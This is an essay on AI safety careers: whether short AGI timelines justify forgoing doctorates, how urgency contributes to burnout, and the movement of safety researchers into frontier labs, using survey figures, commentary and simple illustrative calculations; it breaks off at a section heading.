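In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Around 80% still worked in AI safety, though Clay warns that this estimate was quick and partly subjective. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship. Clay didn't record who had turned down or abandoned a doctorate. Fellowships can also lead people into doctorates. Pivotal, another fellowship, reports that some of its 129 alumni have started PhDs at universities including Oxford and Stanford.

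A good study would ask people with doctoral offers for their AI timelines before they decided, then compare those who accepted with those who declined. It would also have to account for job offers, salaries and how much each person wanted a PhD. In the discussion of the essay by Gleave and colleagues, one commenter said that almost everyone they knew who didn't want a PhD had personal reasons, and mentioned timelines in parentheses. If that is typical, timelines cause only some of the decisions to forgo a doctorate, and safety organizations' messages are responsible for only part of that effect.

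### Ten weeks in place of five years

Short fellowships offer another way into the field. MATS (2026) offered a ten-week programme for autumn 2026, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. It now runs three fellowships a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. According to the review, many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

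Employers recommend these programmes. For *Survey results* (2025), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and its cofounder, Todd, surveyed 38 people running organizations that work on AGI. When asked how newcomers could best build their skills, respondents most often named courses from the training organization BlueDot, followed by fellowships such as Talos and MATS.

Shortcuts also appealed to people before the current forecasts, because saving years of training is attractive regardless of when AGI arrives. *AI safety researcher career review*, an earlier guide from 80,000 Hours, described a researcher called Daniel who got a job after six weeks of preparation, whereas his PhD might have taken six years.

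A fellowship probably can't teach everything that a doctorate does. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needed. It reports that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Three months is therefore probably too short to teach independence as well.

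Fellows can keep learning in a job, but Gleave and colleagues doubt that most jobs teach people to set a research direction. Companies often choose projects from the top down, and nonprofits often have fixed plans and junior staff who can't offer much supervision. They also point out that most research leads in industry have PhDs. This could be because doctorates produce good researchers, or because universities admit people who would have become good researchers anyway. Someone replying in the discussion conceded that admissions might account for much of the apparent benefit. Nobody knows whether the typical doctorate meets a threshold of 1.9, or even 1.4.

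### The argument over advice

Lawsen thought people should worry less about timelines and more about whether a particular doctorate suits them. Supervisors, projects and students vary enormously, and a PhD is closer to a junior research job than to five more years of school. Some careers also require one. A commenter replied that predicted timelines had shortened, so fewer people should be doing PhDs, even if fit still mattered.

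These views are compatible. In the example above, moving to the much shorter forecast raised the threshold from about 1.9 to 2.4. Under either forecast, someone whose doctorate would triple the value of their work should start it, and someone who would gain only 50% should take the job. An honest change in forecasts should keep only the people between the two thresholds out of a doctorate, and there may be many or few of them.

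Other objections to doctorates would apply even if AGI were fifty years away. Academics usually have less computing power than companies and can't study unreleased models. Many doctoral students become depressed, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, and academic incentives have little to do with whether a result matters for safety. One critic of their essay said that many programmes teach bad methods and sometimes reward fraud, so almost any other job would be better preparation than a doctorate under a poor supervisor. The reply was that even a mediocre doctorate teaches basic habits such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty, which safety researchers without this training often neglect. Someone who turns down a PhD because of limited computing power or a bad supervisor hasn't been harmed by a short timeline.

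*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) recommends applying even when unsure, since an application is a fairly small commitment and a student who starts can still leave. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* similarly advises that it is sometimes worth starting a PhD without finishing it. The option to leave makes a doctorate much less risky than the table suggests, because the student commits to one year at a time. A doctorate is also easier to leave than to enter, since someone who applies in December usually can't start until the following September. The option to leave is worth less if AI progress is so sudden that the student learns about it too late to do anything useful.

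80,000 Hours has changed its emphasis. Its 2023 guide, *AI safety technical research career review*, told readers that getting into a top-ten machine learning PhD would put them on track to become a research lead. In May 2026, Todd discussed his new book with Qureshi (2026), the host of the organization's podcast. He said that people with the best forecasting records were telling him there was a 10% chance of AI research being automated that year, and he cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that the chance was 60% by the end of 2028. He also said that people could move into some roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

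But he was talking about operations, communications and policy, which few people prepare for with a machine learning PhD. He also described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needed to bet on the shortest. A new graduate has little influence now and can gain a lot by training, whereas a senior government official may have the most influence today. The arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion. Someone who remembers only "60% by 2028" and "a couple of months" could still conclude that there is no time for a doctorate.

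### Who goes without

If AGI arrives late, the student who left or never began a PhD bears the most certain loss. A professorship requires a PhD, and *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* notes that government agencies care more about credentials than small start-ups do. Returning later is possible, but Gleave and colleagues warn that moving from an industry job to a doctorate means a massive pay cut.

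Some careers suffer little from a missing or unfinished doctorate. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, found that 43% of safety-related jobs advertised by 80,000 Hours listed research skills, but only 8.6% of leadership jobs did. Most leadership jobs listed management skills, often combined with operations, policy or strategy. However, Zurek identified leadership jobs from titles such as "Director" and "Head", so we can learn little from these figures about people who lead research without such a title.

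People who leave university early also risk finding no job. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organizations. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. The count is small and misses unadvertised jobs, but it suggests there are far too few junior roles for the thousands of new fellows each year. A commenter on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* complained that the field tells people the world needs them to work on AI when there don't seem to be enough jobs for half of the good candidates. An organization can recruit from a large pool of applicants without paying those it turns down, some of whom will move between short grants and temporary posts.

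Universities lose a researcher and perhaps a future supervisor, who might have trained many safety researchers over a career. The safety field also loses outside money, because universities typically pay doctoral students who work on safety, while independent researchers need grants from the field's own funders. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that dropping out may upset a supervisor and hurt the safety community, presumably by making professors warier of later students from it.

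Losing this training eventually harms some safety organizations too. People interviewed by MATS described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organizations with money to hire turn promising people away. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar problem from conversations with more than ten hiring managers, who most wanted people able to lead work independently. The organizations in the MATS interviews also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years and to make research judgement more valuable. If they are right, students who leave doctoral programs early for junior jobs are giving up the training that will soon be scarcest.

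Recent short-timeline messaging can't have caused much of the present shortage. Someone finishing a five-year doctorate now started around 2021, and senior researchers started earlier. The effect of doctorates abandoned in 2026 would appear from about 2031, when it will be hard to trace to any particular organization.

That delay weakens the deterrent considerably. Suppose that hiring a student now is worth 1 to an organization, and that the field will lose 10 five years from now because it has one fewer research lead. If the organization would have had a one-in-ten chance of employing that person, its share of the loss is 1. With the same yearly discount factor of 0.85 as before, that is equivalent to a loss of only about 0.44 today, even if the organization is sure that AGI won't arrive first. The organization therefore gains by hiring the student, although the field's discounted loss is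 more than four times the organization's gain.

Training programmes and research groups have the most reason to resist this. MATS has relied on more than 100 mentors to train 446 fellows over four years, and it can't grow without more mentors. A shortage of mentors would hardly affect a campaign that mainly needs volunteers and donations. But even MATS would share the benefit of persuading a student to finish a doctorate with any other organization that might later hire that student.

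## Burnout and who pays for it

Abandoned doctorates would leave the safety field with fewer research leads several years from now, but exhaustion can within months drive out people the field has already trained.

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that hasn't been successfully managed. It involves exhaustion, cynicism about the job or mental distance from it, and reduced effectiveness. WHO applies the term only to work and doesn't classify burnout as a medical condition. Researchers still argue about the details, and *The physical activity paradox* cites critics who think exhaustion and cynicism are the core symptoms and feeling ineffective is probably a consequence of them.

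People burn out even in jobs that don't deal with a frightening subject, such as call-centre work. *Is Stress in Contact Centers Inevitable?* lists excessive workload, lack of control and low pay among the risk factors. So we need a reason to think that a short timeline adds to the risk.

### How a deadline could exhaust people

Suppose a researcher comes to believe that AGI will arrive in two years. A two-week holiday would use about 2% of the time left, compared with roughly 0.1% of a thirty-year career. The researcher skips it, works most evenings, and puts off exercise, friendships and perhaps children until after AGI arrives. This may well get more done for a few weeks. But people who are tired and hurried make worse decisions and choose projects that finish quickly over projects that matter. When the results disappoint them, they work even longer. Eventually some of them leave, and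 their colleagues have to take over their work.

Anna Salamon, who has been involved in AI safety since at least 2008, describes her own experience in the discussion of *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Salamon, 2022). Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, partly because of short timelines and partly because of her ability to contribute. The people she consulted mostly thought her reasoning was sound, both then and a few years later. She nevertheless drifted into a kind of depression in which she found it hard to care about anything. This is one person's account, written years later.

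The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, says hurry makes some volunteers frustrated with protests, which need a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather make a video that might go viral, because they can do that alone in a few days, even though it will probably achieve little. They also accuse her of not taking the danger seriously, because her strategy will take three to six years. She suspects that many people repeat "three years" as a mantra, telling themselves they only have to keep going until then, when they will either have succeeded or be dead. She fears that some are so burned out that they begin to see an upside to dying.

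### What people in the field report

*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* draws on Ivanov's work as a psychotherapist for people in the field. One of his examples is an undergraduate who is always either working on AI safety or thinking about it. He burns out, doesn't understand what has happened, and becomes depressed because he can't work. Another is a recent graduate who gets rejected by every safety organization he applies to and reluctantly takes a job elsewhere to pay his bills. Ivanov changed the details to protect people's identities, and therapists mostly see people who are already struggling, so we can't tell from these examples how common either problem is.

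The best numbers come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, discussed in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Rodriguez (2026). His team asked people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), animal welfare and similar causes about the psychological difficulties of their work. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of these, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% reported some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. About 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said the difficulties had at least moderately harmed their effectiveness. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

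People who are struggling may have been more likely to answer such a survey. Even without that problem, a sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about eleven percentage points on the burnout figure. The survey also included people who work on factory farming, which has no equivalent of an AGI date.

The 59% is in line with the rate among other activists, about 50–60% of whom burn out, according to an estimate quoted by Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025) in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*. By that standard, people in Greenberg's survey seem fairly ordinary. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts burnout at 4–7% of the general working population, but that figure isn't comparable because Greenberg counted anyone who reported some experience of burnout, and people use that word for anything from a loss of motivation to being unable to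 function.

Long hours may not be the main problem either. Someone who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a Bay Area workplace for people from many AI safety organizations, described a fellow resident who arrived with good connections and a plan to change careers, but quickly burned out and went back to a more conventional path. Constant talk about AI, over lunch, at home with housemates and at parties, seemed to contribute along with the workload. An experienced programme manager suggested that people burn out even on moderate hours if the stakes make every evening off feel hard to justify. A near deadline would make that worse, but the stakes could cause it without one.

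### Activists with and without a deadline

Climate activists are a useful comparison because they also feel that time is running out. Lord and colleagues interviewed five in Austria who had needed to stop or drastically cut back their activism because of stress. One, Hazel (a pseudonym), thought the pressure was much higher than in other kinds of activism, which have no time limit for their goals. Another, Beppo, said the climate catastrophe made him sad but didn't put him under pressure. However, his colleagues reacted to problems in "panic mode", and calming them down took a great deal of effort. So a sense of urgency can exhaust even people who don't share it. The interviews don't show how often this happens, since there were only five participants, all chosen because they had burned out.

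Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, compared 18 young Californian volunteers who were still active with 17 who had left. Of those who stayed, 78% described burnout or overwork as an obstacle, compared with 53% of those who left. If burnout were the main reason for leaving, we would expect those who left to mention it more.

The groups differed more in loss of hope. Six of the 17 who left said they had felt that climate breakdown would happen whatever they did, compared with one of the 18 who stayed. More of those who left also disagreed with their organization's strategy. However, the groups are very small, and with 61 themes to compare, some differences of this size could easily be due to chance. People with the worst burnout may also have been the least likely to agree to an interview about activism.

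Activists who face no deadline burn out too. *Burnout among disability activists in England* (Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 people using a standard questionnaire that measures exhaustion and disengagement separately. The activists were significantly more exhausted than disengaged. They mainly blamed the barriers disabled people face, not their activism. Their own ratings of their burnout closely matched their questionnaire scores, which is a reason to take self-reports like those in Greenberg's survey fairly seriously.

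Paul Gorski, who studies activist burnout, interviewed 17 American animal rights activists, who blamed their burnout on their movement's culture and in-fighting as well as their own psychology. He had earlier co-written *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, based on interviews with 22 people, and went on to interview more than a hundred. He told VICE, for *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*, that roughly half of those who reported burnout had left their movements for good. His interviewees weren't a random sample, but if the true figure is anywhere near half, burnout harms movements far more than a few months of sick leave would.

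### Lost hope, fear and short contracts

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope, not from overwork. People are miserable when they work on something they don't expect to succeed and believe they will die if it fails. The post's main evidence is that many people take weeks or months off and come back with the same problem. This is an informal observation, but it makes sense that rest wouldn't cure hopelessness.

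Greenberg's figures count against the word "usually". Only 29% of his respondents reported hopelessness or depression, so at least half of those who reported burnout reported neither. Some may have had little hope without choosing that answer. A few said working on the problem had relieved their hopelessness, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the work were causing it.

Short timelines can also make people lose hope, because a plan that needs ten years looks futile if there are only three. So the two explanations overlap, and a safety organization that says "AGI by 2028" could cause burnout even if nobody works longer hours. But people can also lose hope because they think alignment is impossible or governments won't act, and they may think so whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2050.

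Fear doesn't require short timelines either. In Greenberg's survey, 22% of respondents selected fear of death, their own or other people's. A parent who puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 20% has good reason to be afraid even if they don't think AGI is imminent.

Insecure work is a more mundane explanation. Many people enter the field through fellowships lasting a few months, and then have to apply for an extension, a grant or a job. MATS followed up 18 fellows from one cohort five months after their extensions ended, and found about three in jobs at established organizations and about three unemployed. Postdocs are at a similar career stage, with insecure jobs but no AGI deadline, and many are also unhappy. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey who had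 considered cutting back or leaving. But some AI safety fellowships pay quite well, so if fellows are as distressed as postdocs, the subject may be adding to their distress.

A study that followed the same people for a year or two could help separate these causes. It would need to record their working hours, exhaustion, contracts, estimates of the chance of extinction and expected dates for AGI. Sudden changes in forecasts would be especially useful, because few people's contracts can have changed as a result of, for example, Lifland and colleagues shortening their timelines in November 2026. If deadlines cause burnout, people who then shortened their own timelines should have started working longer hours and become more exhausted some months later. If insecurity is the main cause, distress should rise as contracts run out and fall once people get permanent jobs, whatever they think about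 AGI. If the cause is fear of extinction, two people who both put the risk at 20% should be about equally distressed, even if one expects it in 2028 and the other in 2050.

Time off would be another test, since it should help people who are overworked more than people who have lost hope. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests that people check whether they feel hopeless about everything or only about AI, because general hopelessness is more likely to be a symptom of depression than its cause. They can also check whether the pessimism about AI or the depression came first. Someone who has been pessimistic about AI for years but was fine until last month should probably look for another explanation.

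Even a good study of this kind would measure the effect of believing in short timelines. Many people in the field form their own views about AGI, so only part of that effect would come from what safety organizations say.

### The case for a sustainable pace

Salamon's advice depends on how long an emergency lasts and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep may help someone with five hours to solve a problem, but not someone with a year. And when nobody knows how to solve it, people should avoid sacrificing general abilities, such as learning new subjects and thinking clearly, for progress on a plan that may be wrong. In 2022 she thought the period of greatest danger could be two years away or more than thirty. Her argument rested more on not knowing what to do than on how long the emergency would last, so shorter timelines don't defeat it. She told a commenter that giving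 up hobbies and deep interests would probably be unhelpful in most cases even if AI were five years away.

We can test the first point with the two forecasts from the doctorate example. Suppose someone working at a sustainable pace produces 1 unit of useful work a year until AGI arrives, while someone who sprints produces 1.5 a year for two years and then burns out. These numbers favor sprinting, because few people can keep up 50% more output for that long.

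| Forecast | Sustainable pace | Sprint, then leave for good | Sprint, take a year off, then return to a sustainable pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's earlier forecast | 7.5 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| The much shorter forecast | 4.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Sprinting is slightly better if everyone recovers within a year, and much worse if they never come back. If half of them leave for good, as Gorski found, sprinting yields about 5.1 under the first forecast and 3.2 under the second. Sprinting is worthwhile only if the chance of leaving for good is below about 3% under the first forecast and 14% under the second. Someone certain that AGI will arrive within two years should sprint, but hardly anyone has grounds for such certainty.

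One objection is that some people do need to hurry. When the head of PauseAI US urged people to settle in for a "long war", a commenter asked whether everyone should then give up on scenarios with the shortest timelines. She asked in reply whether people were really working on those scenarios or just panicking, and added that if nothing could work within three years, they should do things that take longer. This is a good answer for campaigners whose quick projects achieve little, but it wouldn't apply to an engineer with a specific safeguard to finish before a model's release.

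Rob Bensinger raised a different objection to Salamon's essay. He agreed with much of it but thought many people needed to hear something closer to the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves and could do harder things without falling apart. Salamon had also worried that people who say they will have children after AGI arrives may, at a deeper level, be giving up on having them. Bensinger pointed out that preventing a catastrophe is one way to protect the children people hope to have.

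Another commenter compared AI safety to a marathon of unknown length and wondered whether people were deliberately playing down the uncertainty to maintain a sense of urgency, which is close to the accusation about incentives.

### Replacing people who burn out

Burnout mostly harms the person who burns out. Someone who postpones having children for five years may lose the chance to have them. One person who had left work with children for a career in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, said that years of struggling had damaged their confidence and finances and left them less able to do their old job. Partners and children presumably suffer too, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

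When someone burns out, their colleagues are usually the next to suffer. One climate activist told Castiglione et al. that when volunteers' commitment fluctuates, the most dedicated people take on more work and burn out in turn. Gorski similarly argued that whole movements can't be as effective when they are always mentoring newcomers.

How much the employer loses depends on how quickly it can find someone equally good. Suppose again that an overworked employee produces 1.5 units a year for two years and then leaves. If hiring and training a replacement takes three months, the employer gets 3 units every 27 months, or about 1.33 a year, which is more than the 1 a year it would get from someone working at a sustainable pace. If replacement takes a year, the employer gets exactly 1 a year and gains nothing from the overwork. If long hours raise output by a more realistic 20%, the break-even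 point falls to about five months.

An employer can probably replace a junior employee within a few months, because so many people finish fellowships each year and so few junior jobs exist. This removes much of the financial reason to prevent burnout, although many employers will still care about their staff. If short-timeline messaging attracts more applicants, it makes replacing staff even cheaper.

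This stops working when the employee is hard to replace. Research leads take years to train, and a senior evaluator may have built trust with AI companies that a successor can't inherit. When people like this leave, their junior colleagues also lose a supervisor. Replacement becomes harder, too, if former staff warn others away. Experienced lawyers or security engineers considering a move into AI safety already have good jobs, so they are more likely to listen to such warnings than a student who badly wants to get in. A campaign that relies on slowly building a base of protesters also needs many of the same volunteers to be there in five years.

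The prospect of burnout, like that of abandoned doctorates, does little to restrain an employer that sincerely expects AGI within two years. It matters most to an organization that depends on senior staff and privately expects to be around for a long time.

The organization that spreads the message may not employ the person who burns out. A training programme can use urgency to attract an applicant, place them at a research group and report the placement as a success. If that person burns out six months later, the research group has to find a replacement, and the programme may have another cohort of graduates ready to apply.

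## Safety talent moving into frontier labs

Unlike people who burn out, who may give up AI safety altogether, people who leave a nonprofit for a frontier lab usually carry on with similar work, often with better pay and equipment. Their move could therefore help the field even though the nonprofit loses them.

### From a short timeline to a company job

If AGI arrives in 2029, the company that builds it probably already exists and probably already employs many of the people who will train it, test it and decide whether to release it. A safety researcher there could try out a safeguard on the real system. Other routes might be too slow. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 won't finish until about 2032, a bill can spend years in a legislature, and a new institute has to find money and staff before it can do much. New employees also need time to earn their colleagues' trust, so anyone who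 accepts this argument should try to join a lab soon.

As with doctorates, the strength of the argument depends on the whole forecast. Suppose a researcher can either start a safety job at a lab in January 2027 or spend four years helping to set up a regulator that would open in January 2031. Under Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, if arrival is equally likely throughout each period, there is about a 55% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived before the regulator opens. The regulator is then the better choice if it would do at least 1.8 times as much good as the lab job. Under the much shorter forecast from the doctorate example, the chance falls to about 28% and the threshold rises to about 3.6 times. A regulator with power over every company might meet even the higher threshold, but the researcher could take credit for only part of what it did.

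The argument also assumes that people outside the labs can't do much quickly. One writer on AI policy careers similarly forecasts that AI may be able to fully automate AI research in about four years and possibly in one, but doesn't conclude that everyone should join a company. The writer recommends staying flexible and close to where political opportunities are likely to open, and has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on a narrow policy question within a year. A job at a lab doesn't guarantee influence either, since a junior engineer may have no say over whether a model is released, while an official who can block the release does.

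### Pay, access and mentors

Other reasons to join a lab have nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. Labs can offer shares as well as salaries, and they have far more computing power than most universities and nonprofits. Their staff also see new models first, which would attract anyone who wants to study the most capable systems, even if AGI were thirty years away. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving prestigious universities for companies whose models are months ahead of the public's. They add that for the median researcher at OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour.

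We can't easily say how much of this movement is due to pay. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, collected salaries at American safety nonprofits from tax filings for 2019 to 2023, for a review of pay at MATS. But those filings leave out many people earning under $100,000, and they are too old to show how much more a researcher would earn by moving to a lab today.

Personal connections also help safety researchers move into frontier labs. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and nonprofits. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A fellow whose mentor works at Anthropic is more likely to hear about jobs there and to have someone who can recommend them.

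Short timelines could make some of these attractions stronger. Savings and a chance to work with the newest models are both worth more to someone who expects AI to take over their job soon. But the former MATS fellow who paused a PhD to join Anthropic gave both reasons without mentioning timelines, so we can't infer someone's timeline from their decision to join a lab.

### Where safety researchers work

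Estimates of how many safety researchers work at labs differ. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 604 full-time technical safety staff worldwide, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four labs account for 90 people, or about 15% of the total. The UK government's AI Security Institute had 50. The figures are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and they exclude lab employees who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

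Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, found roughly 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, about four times the earlier count. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI only two or three. If we add the 514 technical staff whom the 2025 analysis found elsewhere, labs employ about 42% of the total. The two counts come from different years and probably define safety work differently, so the true share could easily be a third or a half.

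Someone who has kept spreadsheets on this for years gives a still higher estimate. They think Anthropic alone employs about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism, giving more weight to people they consider more talented. Another commenter doubted this figure, especially if it was meant to include non-technical staff. Labs seem to employ a much smaller share of the people who work on policy. The 2025 analysis found about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, with ten each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none listed at Anthropic.

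Figures for training programmes are also vague. In advertising its ninth programme, MATS said 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It counted more than 200 people at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, but didn't give a separate figure for the labs. The 2025 alumni survey doesn't provide a usable one either, because its categories for labs and safety organizations overlap.

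In its 2024 analysis, MATS listed three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two worked on pretraining (the first stage of training a large model) at Anthropic, though one of the two also worked on alignment. Three people is a small number, but a move like theirs takes a researcher away from the safety field and may also bring AGI closer.

None of these figures covers where lab employees worked before. If most of them came straight from university or from other companies, labs may have grown without taking many people from nonprofits.

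### What people who moved have said

Joe Carlsmith made the best-documented move by a senior person. He had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that the work suited his background and that he wanted to see up close the companies he had been writing about. He also wanted to work with the people most likely to put alignment plans into practice. He thought the stakes were rising rapidly, but he gave no date for AGI and didn't argue that slower approaches would come too late.

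Two of his colleagues left for nonprofits in the same year. Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a research group, and Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research. One of the team's main questions had been whether advanced AI would arrive soon, so all three presumably knew the arguments for short timelines well, but only one chose a lab.

The people who did connect their decision to a short timeline were leaving labs. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that we may share the world with AI agents smarter than any living human within the next couple of years. He concluded that he should join METR, which assesses AI companies from outside. He thinks governments won't find the political will to restrain AI while only company employees can see how fast it is advancing, and that a company could even lose control of its systems without the public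 knowing.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted much more attention. He wrote in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post drew more than 115 million views within a day or so. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had joined from OpenAI only four months earlier and left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI equity. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His resignation was therefore based on a prediction about how the company would behave, and his experience there is weak evidence that safety staff had already failed.

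People who quit a lab in alarm have an obvious reason to explain themselves in public, while people who join one out of the same alarm may just start work. So we can't conclude from these cases that short timelines drive more people out of labs than into them. But the cases do show that people can accept a very short timeline and still reject the argument for joining a lab.

### The dispute over working inside labs

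Career advisers have recommended lab jobs for years. The older 80,000 Hours guide that described Daniel's six-week route into the field, through a job at OpenAI, listed OpenAI and DeepMind among the leading places to do safety research. It also recommended that some safety-minded people join ordinary AI research teams, where they could encourage concern for safety, especially if they became managers.

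Carlsmith gives a fuller defence, arguing that labs can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models and publish the results, set an example for the rest of the industry, and give governments credible evidence that AI is dangerous. They can also use their own AI systems to speed up alignment research. He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things when they would severely damage its business. Staff may have some power to change their employers' priorities, though. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt that is reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic.

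On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter asking safety-minded staff to leave. He acknowledged that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company has to win because its rivals would be less responsible.

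Bengio has an interest in persuading people to leave the labs. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, so it should be able to pay many of those who respond. His letter also shows a safety organization using urgency to attract talent out of the labs, which is the opposite of what the long-run defence predicts.

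Carlsmith and Bengio both think that no company is ready to build superintelligence safely, and Carlsmith thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try. They disagree mainly about the effect of safety work inside a company. Suppose a researcher finds a way to stop a model deceiving its users. This makes the world safer if the company would have released the model anyway, but it may speed up the release if the company would otherwise have delayed it. Which case is more common depends on how often safety problems delay releases, and outsiders have little information about that.

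How dangerous someone thinks AI is doesn't determine whether they will work at a frontier lab either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Hubinger didn't resign with Coxon, although *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet.

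According to Benton, many safety researchers at labs feel trapped. If their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. Replacement also makes a researcher's job at a lab less valuable than it looks, because someone else could have filled it. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same safety job at a lab, and whoever doesn't get it will work at a nonprofit. Ana would produce 1.5 units of useful safety work a year at the lab or 1 at the nonprofit. Ben would produce 1.3 at the lab or 0.6 at the nonprofit. Together they would produce 2.1 units a year if Ana got the lab job and 2.3 if Ben did, so Ana's taking the job would reduce the total even though she would produce more at the lab than at the nonprofit.

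| | Work done at the lab | Work done at the nonprofit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana joins the lab | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Ben joins the lab | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Suppose Ana would do more good at a lab than at a nonprofit, and is better than Ben at both jobs. The field still gets more done if Ben takes the lab job and Ana takes the nonprofit one, provided her advantage over him is greater at the nonprofit. This could well apply to a research lead who needs little supervision, since labs have other experienced people and small nonprofits often don't. It wouldn't apply to someone with a rare skill that only a lab can use, which is roughly how Carlsmith sees his own work on Claude. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's safety talent, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to it.

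### Telling investors that AGI is near

Short-timeline messaging could also help labs raise money. In a forum discussion about whether to tell the public that timelines are short, one commenter worried that investors who believed this without fearing AI would rush to fund the race. The labs could then buy more computing power and hire more people, and AGI would arrive even sooner.

One researcher, whose paper may have prompted some of the discussion, had worried about this before publishing it but didn't think it had happened. In the researcher's experience, few people sincerely expect AGI soon without being scared by it. Investors who sound relaxed usually mean that AI companies' revenue could grow a hundredfold in five years, not that those companies could soon impose a global dictatorship. Most venture capital firms are also too small to invest in the big labs, so they look for start-ups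 that build products on the labs' models. Anyone can buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, but the researcher didn't notice the share price rising when the paper came out.

This is reassuring about that paper, but money could still reach the labs in other ways. Start-ups that build on a lab's models pay the lab to use them, so investment in those start-ups eventually becomes revenue for the lab. Nor could anyone detect a small effect, or one that built up over many papers and speeches, by glancing at one share price. The researcher also acknowledged that the investors who got in touch might be unusual. The largest investors probably matter most, and the researcher suspected that someone like Masayoshi Son, who heads the investment company SoftBank, believes he already has better information than any public paper. If so, safety organizations have little effect on the people with the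 most money, who can also look at the labs' products and sales.

Another participant in the discussion thought that dramatic events usually go better when people have had time to prepare. That is a good reason to warn governments and the public, even if some investors also hear the warning. It also suggests explaining the danger along with the date, since the original worry was about people who hear only the date.

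If short-timeline messaging does attract investment and speed up the race, that harm matters more to an organization that expects AGI within three years, because it uses up some of the little time left. Abandoned doctorates and burnout matter less to such an organization. One that privately expects AGI in 2060 has less to fear from a few extra billion dollars of investment now. The risk of a faster race would therefore restrain sincere organizations more than cynical ones, so a willingness to take that risk is not evidence of sincerity. A sincere organization may still speak because it also expects the warning to do more good.

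### Who loses when a researcher joins a lab

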